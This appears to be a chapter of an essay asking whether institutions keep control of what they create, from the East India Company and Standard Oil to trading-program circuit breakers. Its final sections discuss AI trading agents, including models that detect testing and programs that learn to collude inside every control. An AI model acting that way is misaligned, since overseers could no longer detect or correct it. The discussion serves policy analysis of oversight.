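Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company on 31 December 1600 and gave it a 15-year monopoly of English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. Later monarchs renewed the monopoly, but in the 1690s Parliament began to insist that only Parliament could grant one. The Company's directors detained a ship, the *Redbridge*, in the Thames because they believed it was sailing for the East. According to *The Government of India*, a digest of the law on British rule there, the House of Commons responded in January 1694 by resolving that all English subjects could trade with the East Indies unless an Act of Parliament prohibited it. In 1698 Parliament let a rival company form in return for a £2 million loan to the government, and the two companies merged in 1709.

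The Company had also tried bribery. A parliamentary inquiry in 1695 found that the Company had spent more than £80,000 on gifts in a single year while seeking a new charter. The Commons sent Sir Thomas Cooke, who had run the Company, to the Tower of London for refusing to say who had received the money.

Charles II had allowed the Company to make war on non-Christian rulers, and it kept soldiers to protect its trading posts. At Plassey, on 23 June 1757, about 3,100 of them, mostly Indians, defeated an army of around 50,000 under the nawab, or ruler, of Bengal. UK Parliament's *Parliament and the East India Company* attributes the victory mainly to a rainstorm in which the Company's troops kept their gunpowder dry and the nawab's did not. Mir Jafar, who commanded a large part of the nawab's army, had secretly agreed not to fight, which must also have helped. The Company made him the next nawab.

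Three years later the Company replaced him with Mir Qasim, who tried harder to control it. The Company's employees traded on their own account and refused to pay the customs duties that Bengali merchants paid. In 1763 Mir Qasim abolished the duties for everyone, so that local merchants could compete. The Company went to war with him and won the decisive battle at Buxar in 1764. The next year the Mughal emperor, Shah Alam II, granted the Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal and the neighbouring provinces of Bihar and Orissa. Robert Clive, who had commanded at Plassey, expected this to bring in £1.65 million a year after expenses, about half the value of the Company's entire share capital. British ministers wanted some of the money, and from 1767 the Company paid the government £400,000 a year.

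The rains failed in 1769, and the famine that followed killed between one and ten million people. The Company kept collecting taxes. Warren Hastings, who took charge of Bengal in 1772, reported that it had collected more in 1771 than in 1768, although he believed a third of the population had died.

Even so, the Company nearly went bankrupt in 1772. It was paying for a large army and had warehouses full of unsold tea. It had also raised its dividend to 12.5 per cent, which cost another £400,000 a year. When a banking crisis hit London that summer, the Company could not borrow enough privately, so it asked the government for help and received a £1.4 million loan.

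### Parliament and the nabobs

The loan gave Parliament its first real hold over the Company's Indian territory. Lord North, the prime minister, argued that the Crown would run the territory better than "Directors incapable of governing it". In 1773 Parliament passed a Loan Act and a Regulating Act, under which the Company accepted that the British state had ultimate authority over its lands. The Regulating Act also put a governor-general and a council of four in charge of all the Company's territories. Until the Company repaid the loan, it could pay its shareholders no more than 6 per cent a year.

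The Regulating Act worked badly. It gave the governor-general only one vote on his council, and a hostile majority overruled Hastings, the first governor-general, for two years. Ministers could do little about such quarrels because a letter took around six months to reach India.

Some of the nabobs, Company employees who had grown rich in India and returned to Britain, bought seats in the House of Commons. UK Parliament's *The East India Company and public opinion* describes the fear that they and the people they bribed would form an "unbeatable" group there. That fear seemed justified in 1783, when the Company's allies helped defeat a government.

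Charles James Fox, who led the government with North, proposed an India Bill that would have transferred control of the Company from its directors to seven commissioners, named by Parliament for four years. The bill passed its second reading in the Commons by 217 votes to 103. The directors petitioned the House of Lords against it, as British History Online's *House of Lords Journal Volume 37* records. Opponents warned that the power to hand out jobs in India would keep Fox and North in office indefinitely. Wilkinson, in *India Bill*, considers these fears exaggerated and attributes the defeat to George III, who resented his ministers. The king let it be known that he would treat anyone who voted for the bill as a personal enemy. The Lords rejected it by eight votes on 15 December, and the king dismissed the government three days later.

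The Company gained from this defeat but could not have brought it about without the king, who was part of the state. The Company was also divided. In April 1784 its shareholders elected three new directors who supported Fox and three who supported his rival, William Pitt, according to *The East India Company “Interest” and the English Government, 1783-4* (1937). Laurence Sulivan, one of the most experienced directors, evidently did not think that the Company controlled the government, since he wrote that its survival "rests upon a Pitt or a Fox being Minister".

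Pitt, the new prime minister, passed his own India Act in August 1784. It created a Board of Control, whose six government appointees could monitor and direct the Company's policies. The directors' resistance had preserved most of their power to appoint people, which Fox would have taken from them. But when they refused in 1787 to pay for four regiments that ministers wanted to send to India, Pitt had Parliament declare that the Board could make them pay. This system of government lasted without fundamental change until 1858.

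Pitt's Act also condemned conquest in India as "repugnant to the wish, the honour, and policy of this nation", but this had little effect. Richard Wellesley, governor-general from 1798 to 1805, conquered huge areas, and the Company's army grew to around 200,000 men. The directors complained about the cost for years before the government replaced him. But ministers had chosen Wellesley, and some approved of his wars, so his conquests are better described as an official ignoring an Act that his superiors did not enforce than as a company defying the state.

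The Company's rights came up for renewal every twenty years, and Parliament used these occasions to take them away. The Charter Act of 1813 opened trade with India to other British merchants, leaving the Company a monopoly only on tea and on trade with China. The Charter Act of 1833 ended its trading altogether, after which it only governed India on the Crown's behalf.

The 1833 Act guaranteed the East India Company's shareholders a dividend of 10.5 per cent a year for forty years, paid by Indian taxpayers. After that, Parliament could buy them out at twice the face value of their stock. Someone with £100 of stock would receive £420 in dividends over the forty years, then £200 if Parliament bought them out.

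In 1857 soldiers in the East India Company's Bengal army rebelled, and the revolt spread across northern India. Parliament transferred the Company's territories and army to the Crown in 1858. The Company then remained only as an office that paid dividends, and Parliament dissolved it on 1 June 1874, when the forty years ended.

### Who lost power to the Company

Historians disagree about how far London directed the East India Company's conquests. John Seeley wrote in 1883 that Britain seemed to have conquered half the world "in a fit of absence of mind". On this view, the Company's officers in India made conquests that nobody in London had planned. Vaughn (2019) argues instead, in *The Politics of Empire at the Accession of George III*, that British rule in India grew out of political conflicts in Britain, and that British conservatives turned the empire towards conquest and the extraction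 of wealth.

The slow post supports Seeley's view, since Clive could not have asked London for permission before Plassey. But the ministers' response in 1767 supports Vaughn's. When they learned that a trading company had acquired the taxes of a country larger than their own, they asked for a share instead of telling it to give them up. It seems likely that officers in India began the conquest and that politicians in Britain kept it going because it paid. If so, the Company departed from its creators' intentions mainly at the start, and they then changed their intentions to match what it was doing.

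By the four tests, the British state did not lose power over the Company. It tried to correct the Company many times, and the failure of 1783 lasted only eight months. But it succeeded slowly. Parliament passed the Regulating Act three years after the famine and eight years after the Company acquired Bengal's taxes. The state took 93 years from that acquisition to remove the Company from power.

Bengal's rulers lost power for good. Mir Qasim tried to correct the Company and failed, and no later nawab had a chance to try. The fourth premise does not cover these rulers, because they had not created the Company, but they and the emperors had let it trade and build on their land, and they could not make it leave. Even here, power passed to people, since the Company's directors could have ordered its employees to pay Bengal's duties, and its shareholders could have elected directors who would.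 Neither group wanted to, and the people of Bengal had no vote in the Company or in Parliament.

### States that competed for companies

In the United States, the problem was that a company could choose which state chartered it. For most of the nineteenth century, states tightly controlled how much capital a corporation could have, what business it could do, and whether it could own shares in other corporations.

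John D. Rockefeller and his partners founded Standard Oil in Ohio in 1870, and a decade later it was refining about 90 per cent of the country's oil. The law did not allow one corporation to own others, so in 1882 the shareholders of some forty companies handed their shares to nine trustees, who ran the whole group. This arrangement gave "trusts" their name. Ohio's attorney general sued, and in 1892 the state's supreme court ordered Standard Oil of Ohio to leave the trust. The trustees announced they were dissolving it, but the same people went on running the companies together.

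New Jersey then gave them a better solution. It had changed its law to let corporations own shares in other corporations, and it charged a fee for each charter and an annual tax. So many companies came that the state could pay off its debts with the revenue. In 1899 Standard Oil put its companies under a single New Jersey corporation, where Ohio's court could not reach most of them.

New Jersey's own position later proved weak. In 1913 its governor, Woodrow Wilson, signed seven laws against monopolies. Delaware had already copied New Jersey's earlier law, and companies began to move there. New Jersey repealed most of the new laws within a few years, but the companies did not come back.

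Ohio and New Jersey come closer to meeting the tests than Britain does. Both tried and failed to correct companies they had chartered, and neither recovered its power over them. But they lost to Rockefeller and other owners, and to each other. If all the states had agreed on the same rules, no company could have escaped them by moving.

Congress could impose such rules on all of them. The Sherman Act of 1890 made it a crime to monopolise trade or conspire to restrain it. The Act did little at first, partly because the Supreme Court ruled in 1895 that it did not apply to a company that had bought nearly all the country's sugar refineries. In 1906 the federal government sued Standard Oil. Two years later the newspaper owner William Randolph Hearst published letters showing that the company had paid tens of thousands of dollars to Senator Joseph Foraker of Ohio. The scandal ended Foraker's career.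 Despite the payments, the Supreme Court ordered Standard Oil in May 1911 to split into 34 companies.

After the break-up, Standard Oil's shareholders received shares in all the new companies, so Rockefeller still owned about a quarter of each, and he became even richer as their share prices rose. The government was plainly able to stop Standard Oil, though it may not have needed to, because competitors had already cut the company's share of refining to about 65 per cent by then.

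Justice Louis Brandeis reviewed the history of state limits on corporations in his 1933 dissent in *Liggett v. Lee*. Florida had taxed chains of shops more heavily than single shops, and chains with shops in more than one county more heavily still. The majority struck down the extra tax on multi-county chains, which Brandeis would have upheld. He wrote that states had dropped their old limits on corporations because they were competing for fees, in a race "not of diligence but of laxity". Some corporations had grown so large that they were "sometimes able to dominate the State", he wrote, and he called them the Frankenstein monster that states had created by their corporation laws.

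Brandeis thought that Florida could still restrain the chains if the Court allowed it to, although people quote him as evidence that companies had escaped control. Four years later the Court allowed Louisiana to tax each shop according to how many its owner had nationwide.

States still compete for charters. After a Delaware judge cancelled Elon Musk's $56 billion pay package in 2024, Tesla moved its legal home to Texas, and in 2025 Delaware made it harder for shareholders to challenge deals with a company's controlling owner. Some legal scholars see nothing wrong with this competition. Ralph Winter, then a professor at Yale, argued in 1977 that a state whose laws let managers cheat investors would attract few companies, because investors would pay less for the shares. This is a good reason to expect decent protection for shareholders, but it doesn't extend to customers, workers or people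 who live by a polluted river, because they don't set the share price.

Countries also compete for companies, but they have no legislature above them that can overrule them, as Congress can overrule the states. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that large multinational companies should pay at least 15 per cent tax on their profits wherever they were based, but the United States later won an exemption from the main rules for its companies. Governments can still act together as long as no powerful country opts out.

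### Regulators who serve an industry

Companies rarely defeat a government as openly as the directors did in 1783. Stross's claim that they have captured democratic institutions refers to a less visible process, which economists call regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the industry they are supposed to control. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that this was the normal result, because industries seek out regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Suppose a rule costs 100 million customers $1 each and brings ten firms $10 million each. Any one of the firms would spend $1 million to keep the rule, but each customer has too little at stake to spend an afternoon fighting it.

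The Civil Aeronautics Board controlled American air fares and routes from 1938, and it protected the established airlines from competition. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications from companies that wanted to start a major scheduled airline, and it approved none. Airlines that flew only within California or Texas did not need its permission, and they often charged about half as much for flights of the same length. Politicians of both parties eventually noticed what this protection cost, and in 1978 Congress took away the Board's control of fares and routes, although most of the big airlines objected. The Board closed at the end of 1984.

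Evidence on the effects of lobbying is mixed. A 2009 study by Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz examined a 2004 law that let American companies bring home foreign profits at a very low tax rate. The companies they studied saved $220 in tax for every dollar they spent lobbying for it. But this campaign succeeded, so its return overstates what lobbying typically earns. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) followed 98 issues chosen to represent what lobbyists work on. The side with more money did not win much more often, mainly because policy usually stayed the same whoever was lobbying. This helps companies that favor the current rules, including those whose earlier lobbying produced them.

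Money does seem to buy access to officials. In an experiment by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, a campaign group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. It told some offices that the attendees were local constituents and others that they were donors. Senior officials met the donors three to four times as often. The experiment could not show whether the meetings changed any votes.

### Whose wishes become law

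The most famous evidence that ordinary citizens have lost control comes from *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They took 1,779 questions from national surveys between 1981 and 2002 that asked whether people favoured a policy change, and checked whether the change happened within four years. For each question, they estimated support among people in the middle of the income distribution and among people richer than 90 per cent of the population. They also recorded which of 43 powerful interest groups supported or opposed the change.

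Gilens and Page first considered the preferences of each group separately, and all three predicted policy. The strength of the relationship was 0.64 for middle-income people, 0.81 for the affluent and 0.59 for interest groups. When they considered all three together, the figure was still 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups, but it fell to 0.03 for middle-income people. They concluded that average citizens had little or no independent influence, and newspapers reported that America was an oligarchy.

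The main difficulty is that the two income groups mostly want the same things, which makes it hard to tell which group policymakers are responding to. Their support for the proposals has a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean that it rose and fell exactly together. Bashir (2015) tested the method on invented data with a known answer. When he gave middle-income people a true influence of about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent, the method still put it near zero in over 20 per cent of trials. Gilens and Page have published a reply that disputes his simulation.

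Bashir also found that middle-income people got their way on 47 per cent of the 185 proposals on which the two groups took opposite sides. This rules out the popular claim that the rich almost always win such disagreements, but it is weak evidence that the two groups have nearly equal influence. Middle-income people were more likely than the affluent to oppose a change, and two-thirds of all the proposals in the data never happened. Someone who opposed every change would have won most of the time without influencing anybody.

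Peter Enns, a political scientist at Cornell, has taken the point about similar preferences furthest. In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, he argued in 2015 that middle-income people would get roughly the same policies even if politicians listened only to the affluent. Gilens replied in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* that people who get what they want by coincidence benefit from a policy without having caused it. Enns then calculated in *Reconsidering the Middle* that treating middle-income and affluent people equally on the policies Gilens emphasised would have changed only about 20 outcomes in more than two decades. Both have a point. Twenty outcomes is not many, but people who get what they want only when richer people want it too have no power of their own.

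Enns (2026) made a stronger criticism in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*. Gilens had earlier tried to separate the groups by looking only at proposals on which their support differed by more than 10 percentage points. Enns showed that this can make a group's influence disappear from the data. An example with four invented proposals shows how.

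| Proposal | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Chance of becoming law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 50% | 35% |
| B | 50% | 70% | 45% |
| C | 50% | 30% | 25% |
| D | 70% | 50% | 35% |

Between proposals A and B, which the affluent like more than the poor do, 20 points more support from the poor goes with a 10-point better chance of success. The same is true between C and D, which the affluent like less than the poor do. But when all four are combined, support from the poor seems to make no difference: the chance of success is 35 per cent at 30 per cent support, averages 35 per cent at 50 per cent support, and is 35 per cent at 70. Statisticians call it Simpson's paradox when a pattern that holds within each part of the data vanishes in the whole. Enns found it in Gilens's real data.

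This does not prove that the poor have influence. Lawmakers who listened only to the affluent would produce exactly the chances in the table, since each is 10 per cent plus half the support among the affluent. Lawmakers who gave both groups equal weight could also produce them, if something else added 5 points to the chances of proposals that the affluent liked more and took 5 points from the others. Enns suggests that this might be organised interests, the very rich or politicians' own opinions. He concludes that the two income groups are too alike in these data to measure their influence separately.

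He therefore treated the public as one group and compared it with the interest groups. The odds of becoming law were about 22 times as high for the most popular proposal as for the least popular, and about 11 times as high for a proposal with the strongest business support as for one with the strongest business opposition. The difference could be due to chance. Public opinion and business both seem to matter, which falls short of oligarchy and fits most earlier research.

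The statistician Andrew Gelman was not sure that this changed the political conclusion. In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated …”?* (2026), he suggested to Enns that rich people do seem to rule, and that most readers had always taken such claims as relative. Enns agreed that influence probably rises a great deal towards the very top. But the "affluent" in these studies had a family income of about $155,000 in 2022 prices, which two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, might earn together. Billionaires are too rare to show up in ordinary surveys, so the data do not measure the influence of the people most readers of those headlines had in mind.

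Different groups get the policies they want under Democratic and Republican administrations, according to research by Agustin Markarian, Jacob Hacker and others (discussed in Grossmann's interview with Markarian, *Which groups win policy under each party?*). If companies had taken control for good, elections should make little difference to which groups get their way.

On this evidence, companies have considerable power over American lawmakers, but it is ordinary influence by wealthy people rather than slow disempowerment. This is because governments succeeded when they set out to break up Standard Oil and to end the airlines' protection, and because the people who gained in between were owners and managers who could have chosen differently.

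The best argument on the other side is that the strongest influence would stop reforms before anyone attempted them, leaving no failed attempts to count. Survey companies mostly ask about proposals that politicians are already discussing. If a reform never gets that far because every party depends on donors who oppose it, it will not be among the 1,779 questions, and nobody will record that the public lost. Researchers could test for this by asking people about reforms that no politician has proposed, then tracking for decades whether the popular ones reach a vote less often when they would hurt large companies. Many such reforms blocked under every party would be much better evidence of disempowerment than Fox's defeat, which Pitt largely reversed within eight months.

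## How trading programs were brought under control

An exchange can stop a trading program in less than a second, whereas Britain took 93 years to remove the East India Company from power in India. The exchange can act this quickly because the program's orders have to pass through its computers. American and European regulators have relied on this advantage since the late 1980s, usually adding a new control after an accident showed it was needed.

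### Halting the whole market

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts or limits trading automatically when prices move too far. American exchanges adopted circuit breakers after 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell by 22.6 per cent in one day. Many funds at the time used portfolio insurance, a rule for selling shares as prices fall.

In a simple version, the managers of a $100 million fund want its value never to fall below $90 million, so they hold shares worth five times the gap between its current value and $90 million. They start with $50 million in shares and the rest in safe bonds. If shares fall by 10 per cent, the fund loses $5 million and the gap halves. The rule now allows only $25 million in shares, so the managers have to sell $20 million of the remaining $45 million.

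Portfolio insurance protects a single fund well as long as someone else is buying. But in 1987 it covered at least $60 billion of shares, and on the day of the crash one large seller sold 13 batches of nearly $100 million each. Three months later, a presidential task force led by the banker Nicholas Brady recommended circuit breakers, partly because a halt gives buyers time to find out how much is for sale.

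Some funds still have to sell when prices fall. A fund that promises twice the market's daily return might have $100 million of investors' money and hold $200 million in shares. If the market falls 5 per cent, the shares are worth $190 million and the investors' money shrinks to $90 million, so the fund must sell $10 million in shares to get back to twice its investors' money. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) cites recent falls in South Korean share prices as evidence that such funds can make a fall worse.

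The first American circuit breakers halted trading when the Dow fell by a set number of points. This happened on only one day, 27 October 1997. The market reopened after half an hour, and the Dow fell another 200 points in about 25 minutes, which ended trading for the day. Regulators then switched to percentages. Under the rules in force since 2013, all American share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13 per cent. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day.

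These rules came into use four times in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread.

| Date | Time of the 7 per cent halt | Fall by the end of the day |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | 12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | 5.2% |

Trading restarted in an orderly way each time, and the index never reached the 13 per cent level. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market as intended, but its members had helped to design the rules, and nobody can know how prices would have moved without them. On three of the four days, shares ended lower than when the halt began. A halt can help when buyers are missing, but it can't remove the reasons for selling. Investors had good reason to think that companies were worth less, so these falls don't mean the halts failed.

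### China's breaker and the rush to sell

China's first market-wide circuit breaker lasted four days. From 4 January 2016, a fall of 5 per cent in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, halted trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 7 per cent closed the market for the day. The index reached both levels on the first afternoon, with less than ten minutes of trading between them. On 7 January it reached the second level about two minutes after trading resumed, and the market closed less than half an hour after opening. Regulators suspended the rule that evening.

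The two levels were only 2 points apart, so when trading resumed with the market down 5 per cent, investors who still wanted to sell knew that a further 2-point fall would lock them in until the next day. It made sense to sell at once, and each sale brought the closure nearer. Economists call this the magnet effect. *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) showed theoretically that traders who fear a halt may trade earlier and so make prices more volatile.

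*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) derives the effect from borrowing. In its model, optimistic investors borrow to buy more shares. They can't reduce their holdings during a halt, so they sell some beforehand, and the closer the price is to the trigger, the more likely the market is to hit it. The breaker also has a benefit in this model, since it narrows the daily price range.

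Evidence for the magnet effect in real markets is mixed. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) studied Taiwan, where a share could not move by more than 7 per cent in a day. Prices sped up as they approached the upper limit, but there was only weak evidence that they did so near the lower one, so panic is not the whole explanation. Abad and Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect in Spain, where reaching a limit started a five-minute auction. This may be because Spanish traders knew they could trade again within minutes, whereas Chinese investors had to wait overnight. If so, a circuit breaker should have short halts and widely spaced levels, as the American one does.

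### Price bands for single shares

A market-wide circuit breaker would not have protected Accenture, whose shares fell to one cent one day in May 2010, because the index never fell far enough that day to trigger one. American exchanges now also set a price band for each share and allow no trades outside it. For most large companies, the band extends 5 per cent either side of the share's average price over the previous five minutes.

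Suppose a share has averaged $40.00, so its band runs from $38.00 to $42.00. Someone sends an order to sell 10,000 shares at any price. Buyers have bid for 3,000 at $39.50 and 2,000 at $38.40, and the only other bid is a market maker's stub quote of one cent. Without a band, the last 5,000 shares would sell for $50 in total. With the band, the exchange fills the first 5,000 and offers the rest at $38.00. If buyers take them within 15 seconds, the seller gets $190,000 for those 5,000 and trading continues. Otherwise the share's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes and then reopens it with an auction.

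The band limits how fast a share can fall but not how far, because it moves with the share's five-minute average price. A share that loses 1 per cent a minute stays only about 2.5 per cent below that average and never reaches the band's lower limit, although after half an hour it has lost 26 per cent.

On 24 August 2015, the price bands that trigger trading pauses helped spread disruption from individual shares to funds. American shares opened sharply lower after a slump in China, and exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. Most of the pauses were in exchange-traded funds, which hold many companies' shares and trade like a single share. A market maker prices such a fund by adding up the value of its holdings, which it cannot do accurately when some of them are not trading. If 10 of a fund's 100 equal holdings have stopped trading and each might reopen 20 per cent lower,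 the fund's value is uncertain by 2 per cent, far more than a market maker earns on a trade. Many market makers withdrew, and one Vanguard fund of food and household companies fell by 32 per cent while its holdings fell by about 9 per cent.

The S&P 500 fell by only about 5 per cent that morning, too little to trigger the market-wide breaker. Exchanges later changed how a paused share reopens. If there are still far more sellers than buyers, the pause now continues and the range of possible reopening prices widens.

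Hautsch and Horvath's *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (2019) compared Nasdaq shares whose trading had been paused with similar shares whose trading had not. Pauses broke the trend in a share's price and helped traders settle on a new price, but volatility and trading costs rose afterwards. This suggests that pauses are worth having for extreme price moves but harmful if they happen too often, which fits what happened in August 2015.

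### Cancelling trades afterwards

Exchanges can also cancel trades made at absurd prices. They cancelled more than 20,000 after the 2010 crash. This protects sellers who lost nearly everything by accident, but it can hurt those who were willing to buy.

Exchanges decided after the crash to cancel trades made at more than 60 per cent below the 2:40 price, so nobody could have allowed for the cut-off when trading. For example, a trader might have bought a $40 share for $15 and sold it a minute later for $25, making $10. The exchange would have cancelled the purchase, because $15 was below the cut-off of $16, but let the sale stand. The trader would then have had to buy a share at $40 to deliver to the buyer, losing $15. Traders who fear this have good reason to stay out of a crash, when buyers are most needed. Rules adopted later that year set the cut-offs in advance, at 30 per cent for events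 affecting more than twenty shares.

### Checks inside the firm

A trading halt comes after prices have moved, but other rules try to stop a faulty order before it reaches the exchange. Until 2011, some American brokers let clients send unchecked orders straight to exchanges under the broker's name. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Market Access Rule, adopted in November 2010, ended this. Brokers must now automatically check each order against limits on price, size and the client's total exposure. If a client with a $10 million limit already has $9 million at stake, the broker's system must reject an order for another $2 million.

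The rule was already in force when Knight Capital's server ran out of control in 2012, and Knight was the first firm the regulator fined under it. Knight had limits but had not set them up to stop that server's orders.

The European Union went further with MiFID II, a set of market rules that took effect in January 2018. A firm must test an algorithm away from the live market before using it. It must also have a kill switch that can cancel all its unfilled orders at once, and check every year that its systems can handle twice their recent peak load. Its records must show which algorithm made each decision. A firm that uses algorithms as a market maker must offer prices for at least half of the trading day, but this duty lapses in exceptional conditions, so it does little to stop buyers from withdrawing in a crash.

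Such checks partly failed at Citigroup in London on 2 May 2022. A trader meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the box for the number of units. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the order came to $444 billion. Citigroup's systems blocked $255 billion of it and passed the other $189 billion to a program that began selling it in small pieces. The program sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader noticed and cancelled the order. Stockholm's main index briefly fell as much as 8 per cent.

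The trader had approved the order despite a pop-up with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The system let the trader dismiss them all at once. A strict limit on the size of any single basket, such as $1 billion, would have stopped the order even if nobody read the warnings. British regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million in 2024. Even so, the controls made the accident much smaller, since less than 1 per cent of what the trader had ordered reached the market. The program sold slowly, which gave the trader time to cancel the rest.

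### Prosecuting spoofers

Spoofers can stay within all these limits, since each of their orders may be ordinary in size and sensibly priced. The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 made it a crime in American futures markets to place an order while intending to cancel it. In 2015, Michael Coscia became the first person a jury convicted under this law, and he received a three-year prison sentence. Market makers also cancel most of their orders, so prosecutors had to prove what Coscia intended. They could because the programmer he hired testified that he had asked for large orders to act as decoys. There would be no such witness if a program had learned to spoof on its own. In 2020, the bank JPMorgan agreed to pay $920 million over spoofing by its traders in metals and government bonds.

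### Taking the prize out of speed

Some economists would rather change the market than police the programs. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), Budish, Cramton and Shim blame the race for speed on exchanges' practice of handling orders one at a time, in order of arrival. Suppose news makes a share worth $10.05 while a market maker is still offering to sell it at $10.01. The market maker tries to cancel its offer, and nine other fast traders try to buy. If all ten are equally fast, the market maker loses 4 cents a share nine times out of ten. It has to recover that money from its other customers by widening the gap between its buying and selling prices.

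Their remedy is the frequent batch auction, in which the exchange collects orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then fills them all at a single price. The market maker usually has time to cancel. If it doesn't, the nine buyers compete in the same auction and bid the price up to about $10.05, so the market maker loses almost nothing. Being a tenth of a millisecond faster than everyone else helps only if the news arrives in the last tenth of a millisecond of a batch, which happens one time in a thousand.

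Budish and his colleagues looked for such races between the E-mini and SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. Between 2005 and 2011, competition cut the typical duration of a profitable gap between the two prices from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the profit from each gap hardly changed.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill measured the cost in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022). Ordinary market data leave out the losers of a race, because an order that arrives too late never becomes a trade. The London Stock Exchange gave the researchers all the messages firms had sent it over nine weeks in 2015, including failed orders. There was about one race a minute for a typical large company's shares, and the winner was often only 5 to 10 millionths of a second ahead. Races accounted for around a fifth of trading, and six firms won more than 80 per cent of them.

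Each race was worth only about £2. Together they cost investors about 42p for every £10,000 traded. That is a small cost to each saver but a large total reward for traders who are slightly faster, perhaps $5 billion a year if the world's other stock markets resemble London's. The researchers estimated that removing the races would cut what investors pay for liquidity by 17 per cent.

Few exchanges have tried batch auctions on their main market, and Taiwan's switched from auctions every five seconds to continuous trading in 2020. Exchanges that sell fast connections, as Stockholm's does, would lose income if speed stopped mattering. Batch auctions would also do little about crashes. In May 2010, the market lacked buyers for about 30,000 E-mini contracts, and waiting a tenth of a second would not have brought them in.

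### Supervisors and AI traders in 2026

All these rules were written for programs that people could describe. Central banks now face the practical question of whether the rules will suit AI agents, which plan and act on their own. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk yet from AI in markets, according to Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. The Bank's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* added in April 2026 that firms did not yet seem to have adopted the more advanced kinds of AI.

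Later evidence also suggests that firms limit the autonomy of their AI. Breeden (2026) said in *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June, that trading firms mostly kept autonomous AI to lower-risk tasks such as research. In an October survey by the Bank of England and another British regulator, 80 per cent of the financial firms that answered in full used agents to support decisions that people still controlled, and 46 per cent had agents that could act within set restrictions. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that only 2 per cent had given agents broad autonomy. The survey covered all financial services, so the figures for trading could differ.

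This caution may not last. In his 2024 speech *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall recalled competing as a young trader to be the first to react to American employment figures. Programs became better at this, money moved to whoever performed best, and no sensible person now expects to profit from doing it by hand. He thought the same could happen with neural networks that choose their own trades. He also expected firms to settle on the same best design, which would make their trades more alike and amplify shocks. A single network can also behave unpredictably, so he suggested that it might be safer to use neural networks only to find trading signals and let simpler, more predictable programs act on them. He understood that firms were already doing this.

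Breeden asked whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. An exchange can already halt all trading. Stopping only the AI programs would be harder and might backfire. Suppose traders want to sell 1,000 contracts and buy 800 each second, and AI programs account for 700 of the sales and 600 of the purchases. Switching them off leaves 300 contracts for sale and 200 wanted, which raises the number offered for each one wanted from 1.25 to 1.5. Such a switch would help if the faulty programs were mostly selling, but supervisors would have to find that out within seconds.

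She also said that expecting a person to approve everything an agent does is "unlikely to be realistic". If an agent places 10,000 orders a day, checking each one for 30 seconds would take a person 83 hours. Citigroup's trader had only one order to check and still dismissed the warnings. Jakubowski (2026), in *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales*, reported in February that people in the industry had similar doubts. The Bank had insisted for years that its existing rules were enough, so Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, described the speech as a potential change of approach.

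For now, the Bank is mainly running experiments. *Project Logos* (BIS, 2026), a joint project with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), has language models manage portfolios in a simulated market and compares them with managers that follow fixed rules. The aim is to find out what makes the models' decisions more or less alike. This could show, for example, whether ten funds that use the same model but different instructions all sell on the same day. As with other experiments on language models, the results may not carry over to real markets if the models detect that they are being tested.

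Hall returned to the subject on 11 November 2026 in *Principals and Agents*, a speech in the Bank of England's *Speeches*. Economists call people who delegate work principals and those who do it for them agents. Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026).

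### What the limits leave alone

Existing controls deal with the second and third of Hall's dangers much better than with the first. Price bands slow a fall, market-wide halts give buyers time to return, and a firm's internal limits cap the loss from one mistake. These controls work even on a program that nobody understands, because an exchange can stop a program without knowing why it is selling. People have tried to stop trading programs and succeeded, often within minutes, which is strong evidence against the fourth premise as it applies to these programs. When a control such as China's failed, regulators could withdraw it the same day.

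Collusion would not set off any of these controls. In simulated markets, programs that learned to collude placed smaller orders than programs that competed, and prices moved less. A real program that behaved this way would stay inside its price band and below its credit limit, and its owner would have no reason to use the kill switch.

Breeden suggested exploring whether supervisors could get trading programs to pursue public goals as well as profit. A firm might train its program with a penalty for trades that make prices less stable. But a firm that did this alone would probably earn less than its rivals and lose investors to them, so the rule would have to apply to every firm. Someone would also have to measure how much each program contributed to a price move caused by hundreds of them.

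European regulators can already require a firm to describe its trading strategies. This is useful when a person wrote the strategy, but if a program learned it, the firm may know little more than that it told the program to make money.

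## Does the record of control carry over to advanced AI?

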